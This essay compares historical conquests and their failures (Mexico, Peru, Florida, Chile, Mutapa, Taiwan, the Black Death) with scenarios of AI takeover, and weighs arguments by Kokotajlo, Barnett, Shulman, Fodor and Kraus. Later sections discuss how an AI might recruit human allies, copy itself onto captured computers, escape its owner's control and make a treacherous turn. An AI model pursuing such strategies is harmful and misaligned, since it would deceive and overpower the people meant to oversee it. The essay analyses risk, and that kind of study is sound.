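The Company's French and Dutch rivals also had trading posts in Bengal, comparable weapons and contacts among its rulers, but neither gained the province. Law was bribing courtiers in the same months as Watts, but he had less money and, in Chaudhury's account, could buy only men the British did not particularly want. The rivals' failures show that weapons, experience and a foothold were not enough to make a particular company the conqueror. They do not show that Bengal was hard to conquer, since at most one of the three companies could have taken it.

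## Failed conquests, and epidemics that brought no conqueror

The campaigns in Mexico, Peru, the Indian Ocean and Bengal are cited in the debate about AI because they succeeded, so we cannot use them alone to estimate how often such campaigns succeed. We would also need to count the failed attempts of the same kind.

Kokotajlo thought that counting the failures would change little. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, he wrote, and "there weren't any other Indian Oceans for the Portuguese to fail at conquering". In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the transcript of a June 2020 talk, a listener asked him for examples of failure. He named no expeditions, but guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and added that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He also supposed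 that some attempts on India had failed before one succeeded.

In the written discussion of the talk, someone recalled reading that India had been conquered 19 times in 21 attempts, "or something like that", but gave no source. Even if the figure is real, it depends on which invasions the compiler counted, and chroniclers seldom record an invader who turned back at the border. Many of India's invaders also brought large armies.

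Kokotajlo worried that the conquistadors might all just have been lucky, and that a selection effect might explain why they look so impressive, though he thought this implausible. A simple selection effect would be enough to make them look impressive, because if many adventurers try and a few get lucky, later writers will pick out the lucky ones.

Many people attempted conquest. Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013), in *Los conquistadores*, describe the conquistadors as armed entrepreneurs who found their own investors and recruited men by promising them a share of the plunder. Failure cost the crown little, so it could license one venture after another. World History Encyclopedia states that few conquistadors made their fortunes. This doesn't measure how often conquests failed, but it suggests that disappointment was normal.

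The surviving records also favour the winners, partly because expeditions that vanished completely sent no reports. Every conquistador had to report to the king, and used these reports to apply for offices and pensions. As Restall and Fernández-Armesto explain, the writers therefore played up their own deeds and left out most of the Africans and Indigenous people who fought beside them.

### Veterans who failed

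Several of the failed commanders had served in the famous victories. Their failures are especially informative because they had much the same weapons and experience as the winners, and the main difference was the target.

Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, later obtained his own licence to conquer Florida. He left Spain in 1527 with about 600 people and lost two ships to a hurricane in Cuba. In 1528 he landed near Tampa Bay with about 400 and marched some 300 of them inland towards Apalachee, where he expected gold but found maize fields and skilled archers. His ships failed to meet him, so his men ate their horses, built boats and tried to sail to Mexico. Only four of them reached Mexico City, in 1536.

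Hernando de Soto was much better qualified. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and had spoken with Atahualpa before the ambush at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, nearly four times as many men as Pizarro had led into the Inca Empire. He also used Pizarro's method, seizing the chief in each territory and making him provide food and porters until the army reached the next territory.

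The method fed his army for a long time but won him no territory, because no chief could give orders beyond his own lands. In October 1540 one hostage, Tascalusa, led the Spaniards into an ambush at the town of Mabila. The Spaniards burned it and, by their own account, killed more than 2,000 people, but lost much of their baggage. De Soto died of a fever beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico the following year.

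Kokotajlo's description of parties that found no empire and went hungry fits both expeditions fairly well. Since neither met an empire, they are weak evidence about how a small force fares against one. Still, de Soto won most of his battles and repeated the kidnapping tactic that had worked in Peru, but he found no centralised state whose officials would obey a captive ruler.

Conquest did not always require a centralised state. In 1536 the lawyer Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada set out from the Caribbean coast of Colombia with about 800 Spaniards, and hunger and disease killed three-quarters of them within a year. The 197 survivors reached the highlands of the Muisca, who had no emperor. According to Restall and Fernández-Armesto, Jiménez de Quesada set Muisca chiefs against one another and lived off their people for two years without losing a single Spaniard in battle. He collected about 200,000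 pesos of gold and founded three towns, including what is now Bogotá. The Muisca were settled farmers with stores of food and treasure, and he could exploit the rivalry among their chiefs as Pizarro had exploited the Inca civil war.

If a few more of Jiménez de Quesada's men had died on the way, his first expedition would probably belong among the starved parties Kokotajlo mentions. He tried again elsewhere in Colombia between 1569 and 1572 and lost nearly 500 Spaniards, hundreds of Africans and 1,500 Indigenous people. He had far more experience the second time, but he found no other society like the Muisca to conquer. He gained nothing from the expedition and later died in debt.

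Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's officers, failed for another reason when he tried to take the northern Inca lands in 1534–35. Dyck describes how Alvarado led his followers, many of them enslaved, through the snow of the Andes, where many died. He then discovered that Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro had already founded a Spanish town at Quito, and the region fell to Spaniards despite Alvarado's failure.

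### Yucatán and Chile

Francisco de Montejo, another veteran of Cortés's campaign, landed in Yucatán in 1527 with about 400 men. The peninsula's Maya lived in about sixteen separate provinces, so he could not win it by capturing one ruler or one city. Provinces that had submitted rebelled once his men moved on. He gave up, tried again in the early 1530s and gave up again, partly because Yucatán had no gold and his soldiers were leaving for Peru.

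Francisco de Montejo's son and nephew began a third attempt to conquer Yucatán around 1540 with a force of a few hundred. They founded Mérida in 1542 and gained an important ally, the Xiu, who ruled one of the provinces. Much of the east rebelled in 1546, and the Spaniards did not suppress the revolt until 1547. By then they had spent twenty years conquering the north of the peninsula, and the Itza Maya further south stayed independent until 1697.

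Smallpox doesn't explain why Yucatán was harder to conquer than Mexico. A disease that covered its victims in large pustules, probably smallpox, swept the peninsula between about 1515 and 1520. The first two Spanish invasions came after it and still failed. Because the Maya were politically divided, the Spaniards had no single centre to capture, though the same division later gave them the Xiu as allies.

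Pedro de Valdivia left Peru for Chile in 1540 and eventually gathered about 150 Spaniards and perhaps 1,000 Andean auxiliaries. He settled at Santiago, then pushed south across the Biobío river into the lands of the Mapuche, who had many local leaders and no capital. In December 1553 Mapuche warriors under Lautaro, who had once been Valdivia's groom, killed him and the fifty or so Spaniards with him at Tucapel. Lautaro had learned how horses tire and how cavalry fights, so he sent in fresh groups of warriors one after another.

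Epidemics helped the Spaniards here too. Typhus and famine struck the Mapuche in the mid-1550s, soon after their victory, and smallpox followed in the early 1560s. The Spaniards rebuilt their southern towns and held most of them for about forty years. But in 1598 the Mapuche killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler of Vilcabamba. Within about six years the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the river. Chile did not occupy the region until the second half of the nineteenth century.

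In Chile, the Spaniards no longer had the advantage of surprise, and the Mapuche had acquired horses of their own. The Incas had not conquered the southern Mapuche either, even with the resources of a whole empire, so the small size of the Spanish force was not the only reason for the failure.

### Defeats in Africa and Asia

In 1569 Francisco Barreto, a former governor of Portuguese India, left Lisbon with about 1,000 men to seize the gold mines of Mutapa, a kingdom south of the Zambezi. In 1572 he marched up the Zambezi valley with more than 500 soldiers, who used guns to defeat much larger forces sent by the Mongas, a people living on the route. But fever was killing his men, and disease was killing his horses. He turned back without reaching the Mutapa court and died in 1573. His successor, Vasco Fernandes Homem, reached some mines from another direction, found that they yielded little,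 and also withdrew.

In America, disease had weakened the defenders and largely spared the invaders, while on the Zambezi it did the reverse. Barnett used this pattern to argue, against Kokotajlo, that disease mattered more than weapons. He pointed out that many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas, yet Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, after they had quinine to treat malaria.

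Kokotajlo answered that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there is not evidence against the strength of their weapons or cunning. The failure would count against his thesis only if healthy European armies had fought in Africa and lost. Barreto's campaign supports Kokotajlo on this point, since Barreto's troops won their battles before fever ruined the army. It also supports Barnett, because the troops gained nothing from those victories once disease favoured the defenders.

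Ming China was also willing to fight the Portuguese at sea. The Portuguese had built a small post at Tunmen, near the mouth of the Pearl River, and had offended Ming officials. Albuquerque's capture of Malacca made matters worse, because its sultan had paid tribute to the Ming and his family appealed to them for help. In 1521 a Chinese fleet of about fifty vessels blockaded a handful of Portuguese ships at Tunmen, and only three escaped. In 1522 about 300 men arrived in a few more Portuguese ships, hoping to restore relations. The Chinese captured two of the ships and later executed many of the prisoners.

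The great land powers of India had mostly left naval warfare to others, and the Portuguese had gained allies there from rivalries between ports. On the Chinese coast they had no ally and fought close to shore, where their ships had less room to use their advantages. But they wanted trade rather than conquest, along with a fortified base, which they obtained in the 1550s when local officials let them settle at Macao.

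The Dutch East India Company held part of Taiwan for 38 years before losing it. In April 1661 Zheng Chenggong, a commander loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty and known to Europeans as Koxinga, landed there with about 25,000 men. The Dutch had roughly 1,200 soldiers in and around their main fort, Zeelandia. On the first full day of fighting, Captain Thomas Pedel led 240 musketeers against about 4,000 of Zheng's men, expecting them to run at the first volley. Zheng's troops held their ground and killed Pedel and about half his force.

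Pedel was outnumbered about 17 to one, as Clive was at Plassey by Clive's own estimate. But most of the army opposing Clive stood aside, whereas nobody in Zheng's army had made a bargain with Pedel. The Dutch also lacked support among the Chinese settlers, whose rebellion they had put down in 1652, and the monsoon delayed relief from their headquarters in Java. A small relief fleet failed to break the siege, and the fort surrendered in February 1662.

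Zheng's troops were veterans with cannon and armour, and he learned from deserters how best to attack the fort. He also had so many more men than the Dutch that he could take very large losses. The Dutch held him off for nine months with a modern European fortress and good muskets, but these could not save a garrison that had no local allies and did not control the sea.

### Epidemics without a conqueror

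Severe epidemics struck Yucatán and Chile, but the invaders still failed or stalled. Something similar happened in parts of North America. When de Soto reached Cofitachequi, in what is now South Carolina, his men saw empty towns and heard that a pestilence had struck two years earlier. They took pearls from the burial houses and moved on. On the Texas coast, one of the four survivors of Narváez's expedition reported that a stomach illness killed half the islanders who had taken the castaways in. Some islanders blamed the Spaniards and wanted to kill them, until one islander pointed out that the Spaniards were dying too.

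These epidemics did not produce conquests because nobody was in a position to exploit them. De Soto was looking for gold, and the castaways in Texas were starving and had no weapons.

Kokotajlo proposed the Black Death as a larger test of whether epidemics leave states open to conquest by small bands of outsiders. The plague swept through Europe and the Middle East between 1347 and 1351, and he thought it was comparable in scale to the epidemics among the Inca, which he believed had killed about half the population by the time Pizarro arrived. If epidemics on this scale make states that vulnerable, small bands of outsiders should have seized states in the 1350s. He predicted that they mostly had not, though he admitted that he had not read the history, and said he would count frequent takeovers as good evidence that disease was important.

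The death rates are close enough to compare. Historians usually estimate that the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and some put the figure near 60%. Cook's estimate for the first Andean epidemic is about the same, and McCaa's for Mexico overlaps with it.

No large European kingdom fell to a small band of outsiders after the plague. France came closest to repeating what happened in Peru. In 1356, eight years after the plague reached Paris, an English army of about 6,000 men captured King John II at Poitiers. The king's son then faced a revolt in Paris and a peasant uprising. While captive, John agreed to a treaty that would have given the English much of his kingdom, but in 1359 an assembly of his subjects rejected it. France had institutions that could refuse a captive king, while in Peru Atahualpa's officials carried out the orders he gave as a prisoner.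 The English settled for less and had lost most of their gains by the mid-1370s.

Small armed bands did flourish in France at this time. Unemployed soldiers formed companies that captured castles and extorted money from the surrounding countryside. In 1360 one group took the town of Pont-Saint-Esprit, near Avignon, and the pope eventually paid the soldiers to leave. None of these companies took over the kingdom.

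Some conquests did follow the plague. In 1379 a company of mercenaries from Navarre seized Thebes, in Greece, and its leaders later took over what was left of the Principality of Achaea, a crusader state in the west of the Peloponnese. But a company of Catalans had taken the Duchy of Athens in 1311, a generation before the plague, so divided and weakly defended Greek states were evidently vulnerable without it.

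The Ottomans are a more serious exception. They were a minor Turkish principality when a claimant to the Byzantine throne brought them across the straits as allies in a civil war. In 1354 an earthquake wrecked the walls of Gallipoli, and they occupied the town, which became their base for conquering the Balkans. The plague had already struck the Byzantines, but their civil wars had begun in 1341, six years before it arrived, and the Ottomans needed another century to take Constantinople.

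Another participant in the exchange with Barnett raised the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541 and recurred for two centuries, and suggested that it had contributed to the rise of the Muslim empires. Kokotajlo replied that no wandering band of 1,000 men had taken over the Roman Empire. That is true, but in 639 an Arab commander invaded Egypt, one of the empire's richest provinces, with an army traditionally put at 4,000 men. Reinforcements at least doubled or tripled it, and the province fell within three years. Egypt had also just emerged from a decade of Persian occupation, so plague is only one of several possible explanations.

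Kokotajlo's prediction about the Black Death was therefore mostly right. An epidemic that kills up to half the population is not enough to let a small force take over a large state. The English case also counts against Barnett's view that mass death destroys a society's ability to organise. In June 1349, while the plague was still spreading, the English crown imposed new wage controls, and it continued to collect taxes. Barnett was describing a 90% loss, but the losses in Mexico and Peru before their conquest were probably closer to England's.

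The test is much weaker evidence about whether smallpox was necessary for the Spanish victories. The Black Death killed attackers as readily as defenders. King Alfonso XI of Castile died of it in 1350 while besieging Gibraltar, and his army abandoned the siege. No invader of a stricken European kingdom had the Spaniards' protection from earlier exposure, or brought weapons or animals that the defenders had never seen. A proper test of Barnett's position would need outsiders who were both better armed and mostly immune, and fourteenth-century Europe had none.

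### Counting a success rate

Calculating a single success rate from these cases requires deciding what counts as an attempt, a small force and a success. The table below covers eleven campaigns, the four successes from the earlier sections and the seven main failures or partial failures from this one. It leaves out Jiménez de Quesada and Alvarado for now.

In the table's middle column, each series of campaigns is one attempt, which counts as a success if the newcomers, or the state behind them, kept most of their conquests for a century. The last column uses the same standard but counts every expedition or assault separately. Pizarro, for example, turned back on two voyages in the 1520s before the one that succeeded. Albuquerque had to abandon Hormuz in 1508, when some of his captains deserted, and lost Goa within months of first capturing it, so each port counts as one failure and one success.

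| Campaign | Kept for a century? | Successful expeditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Pizarro in Peru | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| East India Company in Bengal | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Narváez in Florida | No | 0 of 1 |
| De Soto in North America | No | 0 of 1 |
| The Montejos in Yucatán | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Spaniards in southern Chile | No | 0 of 1 |
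| Barreto and Homem in Mutapa | No | 0 of 2 |
| Portuguese on the Chinese coast | No | 0 of 2 |
| Dutch in Taiwan | No | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 5 of 11 (45%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

A third definition, closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind, counts only attempts to take over an inland kingdom or empire. That leaves four cases (Mexico, Peru, Bengal and Mutapa), of which three, or 75%, succeeded. Leaving out Barreto's expedition to Mutapa because he never reached the court raises the rate to 100%, but this excludes a failure because it happened early.

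Other ways of counting are just as defensible. If a success has to last only twenty years, southern Chile and Taiwan count as successes and the rate rises from 45% to 64%. Four of the failures arguably do not belong in the table. Narváez and de Soto never faced a state much larger than their own armies, the Portuguese did not try to conquer China, and the Dutch in 1661 were defending a colony against a larger invader. Without those four, the rate is 5 of 7, or 71%.

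As in Peru, it can be hard to say when a conquest has succeeded. Dyck recounts that in Guatemala the Kaqchikel Maya first helped Alvarado and then rose against the Spaniards twice, the second time from 1533 to 1535. Whether the campaign counts as a success could therefore depend on whether it is judged as of 1524 or 1534.

The starting date matters too, because a count that begins in 1519 leaves out earlier defeats. Spain had been trading and colonising in the Atlantic since the 1300s (Kicza 1992, *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*). In 1494, for instance, the people of Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, destroyed most of a Castilian army. The Castilians came back, an epidemic struck the islanders, and the island fell in 1496.

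The largest problem is how the eleven cases were chosen. Four are here because people cite them as successes, and seven because they are well documented and failed in different ways. They are not a random sample, and no full list of expeditions exists to draw one from, so the percentages describe only these cases. Adding both of Jiménez de Quesada's expeditions and Alvarado's march to Quito changes 5 of 11 to 6 of 14, or 43%. If Kokotajlo's guess that a dozen parties starved in the Americas is right, and Narváez and de Soto led two of them, adding the other ten to the original eleven would lower the rate to 5 of 21, or 24%.

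Counts of failed conquests leave out plans that nobody attempted. In 1586 Spanish officials and clergy in Manila asked Philip II for 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers to conquer China, and expected Japanese and Filipino allies to join them. The king never sent the army.

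## Which conditions the successes shared, and whether AI would meet them

The table below compares the four successful conquests with the main failures on five conditions that writers have used to explain who won. An epidemic counts only where it hit the defenders harder than the newcomers.

| Campaign | Outcome | Epidemic | Divided opponents | Succession crisis | Defenders' ignorance of the newcomer | Technical edge |
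|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Won | Yes, from 1520 | Yes | Partly: two rulers died in 1520 | High at first | Large |
| Peru | Won | Probably, before the invasion | Yes | Yes | High at first | Large |
| Indian Ocean ports | Won | One minor outbreak | Yes | Minor at most | Low | Large at sea, small on land |
| Bengal | Won | No | Yes | Partly: a new ruler with rivals | Low | Small |
| Florida and inland (Narváez, de Soto) | Failed | In places | Yes, many chiefdoms | None known | High at first | Large |
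| Yucatán, first two attempts | Failed | Yes, beforehand | Yes | No single throne | Moderate | Large |
| Southern Chile | Failed | Yes, in the 1550s and 1560s | Yes | No single throne | High, then low | Large, then smaller |
| Mutapa | Failed | No, disease struck the invaders | Unclear | None known | Low | Large |
| Chinese coast | Failed | No | No | No | Low | Small near the shore |
| Taiwan | Failed | No | No | No | Low | Small |

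The only conditions in the table that all four winners shared were divided opponents and some technical advantage. Epidemics and ignorance among their opponents did little to help the Europeans in Asia. Indian rulers knew guns well, and the East India Company had already traded in Bengal for a century. Only Pizarro benefited from a full war of succession.

The two shared conditions were not sufficient for conquest. The Spaniards had both in Florida, Yucatán and Chile, where they failed or needed decades. Four successes also cannot prove that either condition was necessary, because cases chosen for their outcome may share a feature by chance, and nearly every large society is divided in some way. Still, the failures in China and Taiwan fit the idea that division matters, since the Europeans there faced a united opponent.

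Internal division helped conquerors when someone with an army, a port or a treasury had a use for a foreign ally. Each successful conqueror found such a partner: Tlaxcala, Atahualpa's enemies, Cochin, and the bankers and generals of Bengal. De Soto met plenty of rival chiefs, but none could give him control of a state. The Montejos failed twice in Yucatán, then succeeded on a third attempt, in which they won over the Xiu. People today certainly disagree with one another, so the question for AI is whether some people with real power would back an AI system against the rest.

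In all four successes, the newcomers also had a home base that the defenders could not attack (Spain, Portugal or Britain), so in any battle they risked only what they had sent. AI systems would have no such base at first, because they run on computers in buildings that people own and can find.

### Conquest by accumulation

In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror does this partly by winning battles and partly by offering a better Schelling point than rival claimants to power. A Schelling point is a choice people make without agreeing on it, because each expects the others to make it too. For example, two friends who lose each other in a station may both go to the main clock. Many people may want to be rid of a ruler but be afraid to act alone, and a newcomer who has just won a battle gives them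 someone to gather around.

On this model, the conqueror can fight his opponents one at a time. After each win, he gains allies from the losers or the onlookers, so he takes a larger force into the next fight. Some rivals join him without fighting.

How far a modest advantage takes a force depends on whether each victory brings in more strength than it uses up. Suppose a force of 500 doubles with each victory. After eight victories it numbers 128,000, which is within the range of estimates for Cortés's final army. If it instead shrinks by a tenth with each victory, about 215 men remain after eight, even though the two forces could be almost equally good in battle.

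Kokotajlo said that, judging by their equipment, he would have expected the conquistadors to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they beat empires four orders of magnitude larger. He was looking for a multiplier to connect the two. A participant in the discussion of the talk disagreed with this approach and suggested a model closer to the spread of a disease, in which the size of the conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer once an advantage passes some threshold. Similarly, the richest people are not a million times cleverer or luckier than average, but they stay in charge of enterprises that can grow to the size of the world economy. Kokotajlo agreed and dropped the multiplier.

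The accumulation model explains Mexico and post-1757 Bengal well. It also explains why comparing the two sides' total strength at the start, as in the China argument, predicts outcomes so poorly. But it does not predict where the threshold lies. De Soto won most of his battles, but his army kept shrinking because he could not turn the people he beat into followers. A force that grows this way must also survive a series of risky steps. Cortés lost a large part of his army in one night and could start again only because Tlaxcala stayed loyal.

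An AI system might gain strength in a way that Cortés could not, by running copies of itself on any suitable computer it captured. It would not need to persuade those copies to help. But it would still need people or machines to act for it outside those computers.

### What it costs to hold territory

Another participant doubted that a conqueror gains strength from one victory to the next. In his view, a newly conquered region takes about as many resources to hold as it yields, or more, for roughly a generation. If he is right, each victory makes the next one harder, because the conqueror has to leave troops behind and can't quickly turn the population into soldiers.

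Kokotajlo replied that Cortés relied on native allies during the war and sent native armies against neighbouring peoples immediately after it. Albuquerque used local men to police and garrison his ports. Plunder also paid for reinforcements. Another participant added that the Spaniards left most native power structures in place for years. They worked through local elites, took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and gave Tlaxcala a favoured status. In regions the Aztecs had conquered earlier, Spanish rule replaced Aztec rule.

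The objector accepted the facts but drew a narrower lesson. He argued that newcomers can find supporters at the start of a war, but have poor control when they rule through other people's officials in a language they barely speak. They can also end up fighting rebels for centuries; the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico reportedly ended in 1933. Kokotajlo replied that if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in, no city could ever have afforded an empire.

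That reply is convincing about the long run, but accumulation also requires gains to arrive soon enough to pay for the next campaign. This happened in Mexico, and in Bengal once the East India Company controlled the province's taxes. Chile yielded no comparable surplus, and the Portuguese barely tried to rule beyond their forts.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, discussed how AI would deal with insurgencies in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had defeated the United States with old and simple weapons. Shulman answered that American technology could destroy any fixed position, but the Americans could not suppress an insurgency spread among the population within the legal and ethical limits they observed. He thought AI would be exceptionally good at this, because an occupier never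 has enough staff to watch everybody, but AI systems could monitor people through existing cameras and microphones.

Shulman's answer assumes that the AI already has military dominance and the government's surrender. It therefore weakens the objection about the cost of holding territory but doesn't help explain how an AI would win the territory.

Human and AI colonisers may also want different things from the people they defeat. Patel noted that colonisers usually had a reason to keep the population alive, because much of a region's value lay in its people. An AI system that could do without human labour would lack that reason. Shulman replied that it depends, because disunited AI systems could weaken themselves by fighting while others stayed out of the conflict. But he feared that threats of mutual destruction would deter AI systems less than they deter people, since an AI might not mind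 losing copies of itself as long as some survived with the means to rebuild.

The main limit, as Shulman acknowledged, is the industry that such rebuilding would require. Computer chips come from enormous supply chains that people run, whereas Cortés's men could eat Mexican maize on the day they landed. Until an AI system had its own industrial base, it would depend on the people it conquered more than the Spaniards ever did. Afterwards, it might hardly depend on them at all. The objection that a conquest is hard to hold is therefore strongest against an early attempt.

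### Whether people would take an AI's side

Shulman considers the recruitment of local allies the most instructive part of the conquests. He told Patel that small bands with better weapons could win local battles but were too few to win a war alone, so they became the centre of a coalition. Local people did most of the fighting, and the Spaniards later subjugated their allies too. Shulman thinks human factions, each pursuing its own interests, might similarly do much of the work of subjugating humanity, and that the historical example makes this more plausible. Patel offered India as a second example, where the East India Company allied with one kingdom against another and slowly gained power.

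An AI system might also need fewer allies than Cortés did. Shulman cited the American invasions of Iraq. He recalled a loss ratio of about 100 to 1 and credited much of it to accurate weapons. If an AI could improve its allies' weapons to a similar degree, a small group of allies might be enough.

Humans are divided in ways that an AI could exploit. Kraus (2025), in the book review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and have strong profit incentives to do so. States do not trust one another much either. The book under review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes an international ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. In another review, *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) describes a part of the plan under which nuclear powers would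 attack any country that broke the rules, and doubts that China would accept an American strike on North Korea.

But rivalry gives people a reason to use AI against one another, which is different from wanting an AI to rule. Bengal is the closest precedent. Mir Jafar and the Jagat Seths wanted a new nawab and hired the Company's army to get one, and within eight years the Company was collecting the province's taxes. AI systems already have something like the Company's access, because people find them useful and have let them into offices and homes. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a third review of the same book, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. The Company, however, commanded its own troops and treasury. An AI system still runs on its owner's servers, and it would have to escape or subvert its owner's control before it could act as an independent party.

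James Fodor, a critic of takeover scenarios, doubts that AI systems could win enough followers. In 2022 he argued that Napoleon and Genghis Khan persuaded people through personal presence and a record of success, which a system communicating by text or video would find hard to match. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its money, and if it held territory, they could blockade it. Fodor also asked how an AI would learn to manage people, when many intelligent humans never do.

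Parts of this are now outdated. Collier mentions chatbots whose flattery has drawn some users into dependency and even psychosis, so a system can gain strong influence over some people through text alone. Making individuals dependent still falls far short of commanding an army. Shulman, who takes AI takeover seriously, told Patel that people strongly resist persuasion and that propaganda was no "magic weapon". He regards it as one of many tools that could tip a balance. Fodor's point about dependence on a human representative also holds, although Cortés won while depending heavily on his interpreters and on Tlaxcalan lords.

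Kokotajlo suggested another way an AI could attract allies. All three of the conquerors he discussed gained from claiming to represent a powerful state that would soon send more men. An AI could similarly tell people that they might as well come to terms with it because every later AI would make the same demands, which Kokotajlo said might be true.

Whether allies would be right to accept a conqueror's offer depends on how conquerors treat their allies. James Miller, an economist who has compared AI systems with competing conquistadors, writes that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. He infers that an AI might keep its promises to earn a reputation for fair dealing. The record in Mexico is worse than this suggests. Tlaxcala did keep a favoured status, but the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled their former partners like everyone else. Anyone who knows this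 history has a good reason to refuse such a bargain, a reason the Tlaxcalans did not have in 1519, although refusing is harder for a state that expects its rival to accept.

AI systems might be divided too. Miller imagines several AI factions, each hoping to dominate and afraid that another will move first, and he thinks people could exploit their differences. But Kokotajlo's conquistadors won despite fighting one another. Kraus points out that a superintelligence might face billions of humans and billions of other capable AI agents, all with an interest in stopping any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could collude without us. Kraus answers that giving AI systems the aims people intend might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and need not work perfectly to prevent widespread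 collusion.

Of the five conditions, divided opponents is the most likely to recur, but it is doubtful whether any powerful group would lend its strength to an AI and then be unable to take it back.

### A technical edge, and how to get one

The Spaniards already had their advantage when they arrived. A listener at the 2020 talk asked whether their armour let them hurt the Aztecs without being hurt, so that they never lost ground. Kokotajlo thought this exaggerated. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the enemy nearly wiped them out several times. He thought the modern equivalents would be equally undramatic, such as aiming aids for rifles or steering aids for vehicles. He had also argued in the earlier essay that an AI system only somewhat better than the rest might still take over, even if many were already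 in use and people controlled most of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a far larger gap between AI and humanity. Kraus quotes their comparison of humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". A gap that wide would explain the outcome without precedents such as Cortés. The precedents therefore matter only for AI systems with a moderate advantage, and Fodor's objections are strongest for those systems.

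Fodor argues that developing new weapons takes factories, materials, experiments and skills learned on the job, as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Adding researchers doesn't automatically speed up progress either, since the number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without a clear acceleration in discovery. A reader answered that costs in many industries fall predictably as investment and effort grow, and that a society of AI systems would exchange ideas much faster than a human one. Kraus accepts that a superintelligence could speed up research a great deal, but thinks a system only moderately beyond human ability might find radically new technology hard to build.

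Fodor's examples come from human organisations that worked at human speed in peacetime, so they are a poor guide to the fastest possible schedule. But they do show how an AI's position would differ from that of Cortés in 1519. Cortés only had to ship horses and steel that already existed, while an AI would have to design its physical advantages and get somebody to make them, or take over equipment that people had already built.

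The second route is why Kokotajlo emphasises software. An AI that was much better than people at finding flaws in computer systems might use its opponents' machines against them. But the Portuguese record is a reason for caution about an advantage confined to one domain. Portuguese ships beat almost everything afloat, yet Castro would not follow a beaten enemy away from the river. An AI's advantage in computer networks could similarly end wherever people can disconnect their machines, and how much of the world it could reach depends on how much people connect to those networks.

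### Who is ignorant of whom

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the conquest of Mexico to argue that a more advanced opponent may have ways to kill us that we can't foresee. In Ball's summary, the parable shows Aztecs confidently awaiting the Spanish invaders without knowing that guns exist. Ball did not think much of the book's parables, and remarked that in story after story the sceptics scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly.

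Guns are an awkward example, because Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that handguns mattered little in Mexico. The point still holds for horses, since the Mexica did not foresee what cavalry would do to their commanders. But the parable leaves out what happened after the first surprise. By June 1520 the Mexica had seen horses, steel and cannon for months, and they drove the Spaniards out of the city. Ignorance made the conquest of Mexico easier to begin but did not decide how it ended, and it was hardly a factor in Bengal.

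In a later essay defending their own work on AI, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that the book offered vague theoretical arguments "illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" where readers would expect evidence. They are right that a parable is not evidence, but it can make a possibility easier to grasp, which seems to be this one's purpose.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, drawing on Jared Diamond, saw a different sort of ignorance in Peru. He suggested that kidnapping an emperor at a parley was outside the Incas' frame of reference, as an AI's moves might be outside ours. Another participant argued that the Incas understood deception well, and that European kings who could read about earlier treachery still walked into ambushes. Diamond had stressed the advantages of writing, but Pizarro could not read. The second participant found Kokotajlo's explanation, that the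 Spaniards had more experience, more plausible.

A hostile AI would understand its opponents far better than Cortés understood his. He knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, whereas the most capable AI systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, as Collier notes. People have also had years of experience with AI systems, which the Mexica did not have with Spaniards, but people don't know how the systems work inside. Kraus explains that a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave.

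Time would help the defenders if the danger grew gradually. According to Collier, even supporters of *AI 2027* expect several competing AIs to become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which would give people plenty of chances to notice this behaviour. Kraus makes a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover, in which an AI called Sable launches cyberattacks and starts a plague without anyone ever suspecting it. He finds this implausible because the world would by then have lived through many visible problems with AI. Time also helped the Mapuche, who learned over the years how to beat Spanish cavalry.

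The Mapuche could learn because the Spaniards fought them openly. Researchers worry that an AI system might instead make a *treacherous turn*, cooperating while it is weak and turning on people once it expects to win. Kokotajlo regards Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for this too, since both came to the rulers as guests. Knowing an opponent for a long time is little protection if it behaves well until it is ready to strike. Siraj ud-Daulah's family had dealt with the Company for years, but he still did not know which of his generals it had bought.

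### Epidemics and empty thrones

Barnett thought the conquests of the Americas held a lesson about pandemics and hardly any about technology or strategy. He imagined a small, technologically primitive tribe that was immune to a disease killing everyone else. He argued that the tribe would need no military skill, because it could wait for its enemies to die and then settle their land.

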